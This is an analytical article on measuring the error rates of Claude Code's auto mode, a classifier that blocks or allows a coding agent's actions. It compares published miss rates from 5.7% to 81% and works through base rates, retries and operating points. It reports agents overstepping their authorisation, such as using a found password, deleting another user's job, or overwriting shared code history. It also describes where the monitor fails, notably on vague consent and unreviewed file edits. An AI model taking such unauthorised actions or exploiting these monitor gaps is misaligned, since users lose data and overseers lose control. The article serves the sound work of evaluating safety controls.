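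For both sets of tests, the tester should report the share of runs that include at least one tool call, with the control on and off. A lower share with the control on would suggest that the control makes the agent less active.

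## Using the rates to judge a deployed control

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked permission before most actions, and users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, so anyone judging it has to work out which figure, if any, applies to their own use.

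### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode sorts proposed actions into three tiers:

- **Safe tools.** File reads, searches and other actions that can't change anything run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter.
- **File edits inside the project.** These also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records every change.
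- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier.

In March the classifier was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answered yes, the model reviewed the same material again, reasoning step by step, and could overturn the block. This second stage never reviewed actions that the filter had allowed, so it could only lower the false rejection rate (FRR) and raise the false acceptance rate (FAR).

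The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. It doesn't block actions, so the rates below don't cover it.

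### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

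The 17% is consistent with 9 misses in 52, for which the Wilson interval is 9.4% to 29.7%. No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6%, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. An average over several runs could give 6.6%, but Anthropic doesn't explain the figure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

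The 0.4% FRR is also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say how it checked that the 10,000 calls were legitimate. If 10 of them were dangerous, the control would have caught about 8, so about 8 of the 40 blocks would have been correct and the FRR would be 0.32%. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include calls that never reach the classifier. If they do, the FRR for the calls it reviews is higher than 0.4%.

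### When a model's mistake is what the control should catch

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model that pursues its own goals. For example, an agent might make an honest mistake by treating a shared database as a test copy. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's policy is to block this because the job could belong to someone else.

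Some model errors on legitimate tasks are therefore actions that auto mode is supposed to stop. Li and colleagues left model errors out of both rates when they tested ToolFence. Doing the same for auto mode would leave out some of the failures it is meant to prevent, so dangerous mistakes should stay in the FAR, labeled as model errors.

The classifier doesn't help much with the marking. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up. The tester can usually tell by searching the complete log. But Anthropic's published figures don't separate blocks of invented names from other blocks, so readers can't use them to calculate a benign execution failure rate for auto mode.

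### The comparison with human reviewers

A miss rate of 17% is hard to judge without an alternative to compare it with. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Auto mode judged the same commands.

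The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the other cells follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Having the testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have left 110 misses, which is hardly worth the interruptions. The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

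The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the study has limits. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, auto mode's 1,053 decisions are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. Anthropic also published the study in support of its own product.

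More importantly, the experiment measured only misses, so it gives no FRR to compare with the 89%. The 0.4% FRR from March can't be used because the classifier changed between then and the experiment. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new FRR for the improved version.

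Another August result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. In an independent test with 720 prompt injection attempts, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running with auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

In spring 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine computer administration in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests were often vague, and items the agent was allowed to change sat next to similar ones it had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered.

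The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unauthorised, missed | Authorised, wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Ji and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the 81.0% miss rate by resampling whole requests. Another language model, Claude Opus, judged the actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50. Changing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

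Unreviewed file edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between 17% and 81%, since the miss rate without them is 70.3%. They belong in the 81% because a user suffers the same harm whichever tier let the action through. But how often an agent edits a file instead of running a command depends partly on the simulated environment, so their share could be quite different in another environment.

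Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, which suggests many were fairly blatant. The stress test consists almost entirely of questions about how far the user's consent extends, the judgement behind most of the misses Anthropic examined. The classifier also lacked some information it needed. It doesn't receive tool results, which may be the only place that shows whether a job belongs to the user.

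The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Leaving out that task type lowers the miss rate to 37 of 58, or 64%.

Ji and colleagues say that the two results don't contradict each other. The 17% is a rough guide to how often auto mode misses overeager actions of the sort that Anthropic's employees notice, and the 81% is its miss rate on vague requests where something close to the intended target is off limits. Neither is auto mode's overall miss rate. A company that mostly asks its agents to write code inside one project should give the 81% little weight, but one that lets them tidy up shared servers should take it seriously.

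The stress test also included a baseline with the same model and requests but with auto mode off. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks (29.7%) without auto mode and 42 (32.8%) with it. With one run per request, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. The agent failed to complete most of the tasks safely either way, so little of the overall result depended on the control.

*Ajar* labels actions in a third way, counting any call that a task doesn't need as excess, even a harmless check of a bank balance. By that standard, auto mode allowed 54% of the excess calls, or 30% when weighted by potential harm. It refused only 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls, depending on the run, and the share of benign tasks the agent completed fell from 92.4% to 89.0%.

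The 54% is not very surprising, because auto mode isn't meant to limit an agent to the bare minimum. The 30% is harder to dismiss, because four other defences with the same deciding model, Claude Sonnet 5, allowed between 8% and 11% on that measure. However, *Ajar* could score auto mode only on the calls that the agent agreed to make. The other defences also refused more of the legitimate calls, so auto mode strikes a more permissive balance between false acceptance and false rejection.

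### What the rates mean over 100,000 actions

The FAR and FRR don't show how many blocks will be correct, because that also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and that Anthropic's March rates of 17% and 0.4% apply. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and auto mode blocks 83 of them. It also wrongly blocks about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or 17%, are correct. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.)

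Nobody has published the true share of dangerous actions, so it is worth trying others:

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Misses | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

The control in the middle row stops 83 dangerous actions, with fewer than five mistaken blocks for each one. Five in six of its blocks are mistaken, but this makes it look inaccurate only because dangerous actions are rare. A user who sees that proportion may wrongly conclude that the control is bad and turn it off.

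Both error rates were much higher in the stress test, yet 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct, because more than half of the actions were unauthorised. The share of correct blocks helps predict whether users will trust the warnings, but it is a poor way to compare controls tested on different work.

The length of a session matters too. At 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one wrong block in 100 independent legitimate calls is

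$$1 - 0.996^{100} = 0.33$$

Even this low rate would therefore cause a wrong block in about 33% of such sessions. With the fast filter alone, at 8.5%, nearly every session would have a wrong block, with an average of 8.5 per session. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when the classifier blocks the same harmless command each time it comes up. Clustering leaves the average number of wrong blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions, so the 33% is probably too high.

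The same calculation can check claims about deployed controls. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at an FRR of 0.4%, wrong blocks alone would affect 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 calls. The 10% figure is therefore not evidence for either conclusion unless we know which blocks were correct.

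### How retrying changes the cost of a wrong block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a wrong block therefore leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. It doesn't report how often the agent finds one, and how much wrong blocks disrupt the work depends heavily on that rate.

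In an invented example, a retry wastes one minute and a lost task wastes an hour. If the agent recovers from 90% of wrong blocks, the average cost of one is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 60 = 6.9 \text{ minutes}$$

The 400 wrong blocks in 100,000 actions then waste 46 hours. If every wrong block ended the task, they would waste 400 hours. Getting the agent to recover more often could thus save as much time as a large reduction in the FRR, without changing the classifier's decisions.

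Wrong blocks can also end an unattended run, because auto mode stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session if nobody is there to ask. If errors were independent, the chance of three given calls all being wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. But retries aren't independent, because the agent often proposes something similar and the classifier may block it for the same reason. If half of all retries after a wrong block were also wrongly blocked, a quarter of initial wrong blocks would lead to three in a row. An overnight run would then stop, and the user wouldn't find out until morning.

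Retries also distort the counts. In the stress test, when the control blocked service restarts, the agent retried the commands one at a time. Ji and colleagues point out that this increased both the number of actions and the number of wrong blocks. Thirteen of the 22 wrong blocks came from that type of task. A tester should therefore group a blocked action with its retries and report the number of incidents as well as calls. Dangerous actions need the same grouping, because if the control blocks two attempts and allows the third, the incident is a miss.

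### Choosing an operating point

An operating point is a particular combination of FAR and FRR that a control can be set to produce. Auto mode's two stages give two of them, and allowing or blocking everything gives two more. With $d$ as the share of actions that are dangerous, the average cost of errors per action is

$$d \times \text{FAR} \times \text{cost of a miss} + (1-d) \times \text{FRR} \times \text{cost of a wrong block}$$

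The best operating point is the one with the lowest total. For 100,000 actions of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the choices are:

| Setting | Misses | Wrong blocks | Extra wrong blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | – |
| Both stages | 17 | 400 | 5 |
| Fast filter alone | 7 | 8,490 | 780 |
| Block everything | 0 | 99,900 | 13,850 |

Each figure in the last column compares a setting with the row above it. Turning on auto mode makes sense if a miss is worse than about five wrong blocks. Dropping the slower review makes sense only if a miss is worse than about 780 wrong blocks. At 6.9 minutes per wrong block, those thresholds are 33 minutes and 90 hours of work.

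Most dangerous actions would set the user back by between 33 minutes and 90 hours. An afternoon's work, for example, takes more than 33 minutes to redo but far less than 90 hours, so the deployed setting with both stages looks right for ordinary programming. Recovering from a deleted customer database could easily take more than 90 hours, so a stricter setting seems better when the agent can reach one.

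The threshold of 780 wrong blocks is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how many extra overeager actions the slower review lets through, and in Anthropic's test that was only five or six out of 52. Chance alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 380 to 1,700. The threshold also depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. If 1 in 100 are, it drops to 77, so a company whose agents often face risky choices has good reason to accept more wrong blocks.

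The formula also assumes that every wrong block does the same amount of harm, which is inaccurate for strict controls. With the fast filter alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 legitimate calls on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Each wrong block would therefore be more likely to stop the work, so the true threshold would be higher than 780.

A single setting for all work is rarely the best choice anyway. In the stress test, auto mode was already stricter in environments where a mistake would do more damage:

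| Environment | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 59 of 67 (88.1%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) |
| High impact | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) |

The extra blocks added little safety. The miss rate fell by 13 points, while the FRR nearly quadrupled. Being stricter where the stakes are higher is still sensible, but Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of refusing them, which would disrupt legitimate actions less.

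Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention. Anthropic's data gives some support to the idea that people pay more attention when reviews are rare. Users reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

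### What a report on a control should contain

Results for a product like this go out of date quickly. Anthropic's March figures are for a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, and *Ajar* tested one running on Sonnet 5. For its own comparison, *Shall We Approve?* ran Claude Code 2.1.288 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so its results provide little evidence about auto mode with a Claude model. The default had also changed by then. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

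The table lists what a reader needs in order to use a published rate, with auto mode as the example.

| Item | What to report | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Calls, incidents including retries, tasks or sessions, and how "ask" counts | Anthropic's March rates are per call. It has published no rate of wrong blocks per task or session. |
| Test sets | Source of the cases, who labelled them, and separate results for each kind | The miss rate is 5.7% for synthetic data theft, 17% for overeager actions and 81.0% for vague administrative requests. |
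| Counts | Errors and totals for every rate | The stress test gives all four counts. Anthropic's March figures are percentages and totals, and its 6.6% of 52 matches no whole number. |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each rate, allowing for related cases | Anthropic gives none for its March rates. The Wilson interval for 9 misses in 52 is 9.4% to 29.7%. |
| Model and version | The agent's model, the control's model, the software version, the settings and the date | The March classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since changed the information it receives. |
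| Model-caused failures | Correct blocks of model mistakes, failures with no block, and results with the control off | Honest mistakes count as actions to catch, but no published rate separates them. The stress test has a control-off baseline. |
| Unknowns | Cases that nobody could classify, and the range of rates they allow | Anthropic reports none for the March tests. Six disputed labels in the stress test's sample of 50 move its miss rate by less than 1.5 points. |
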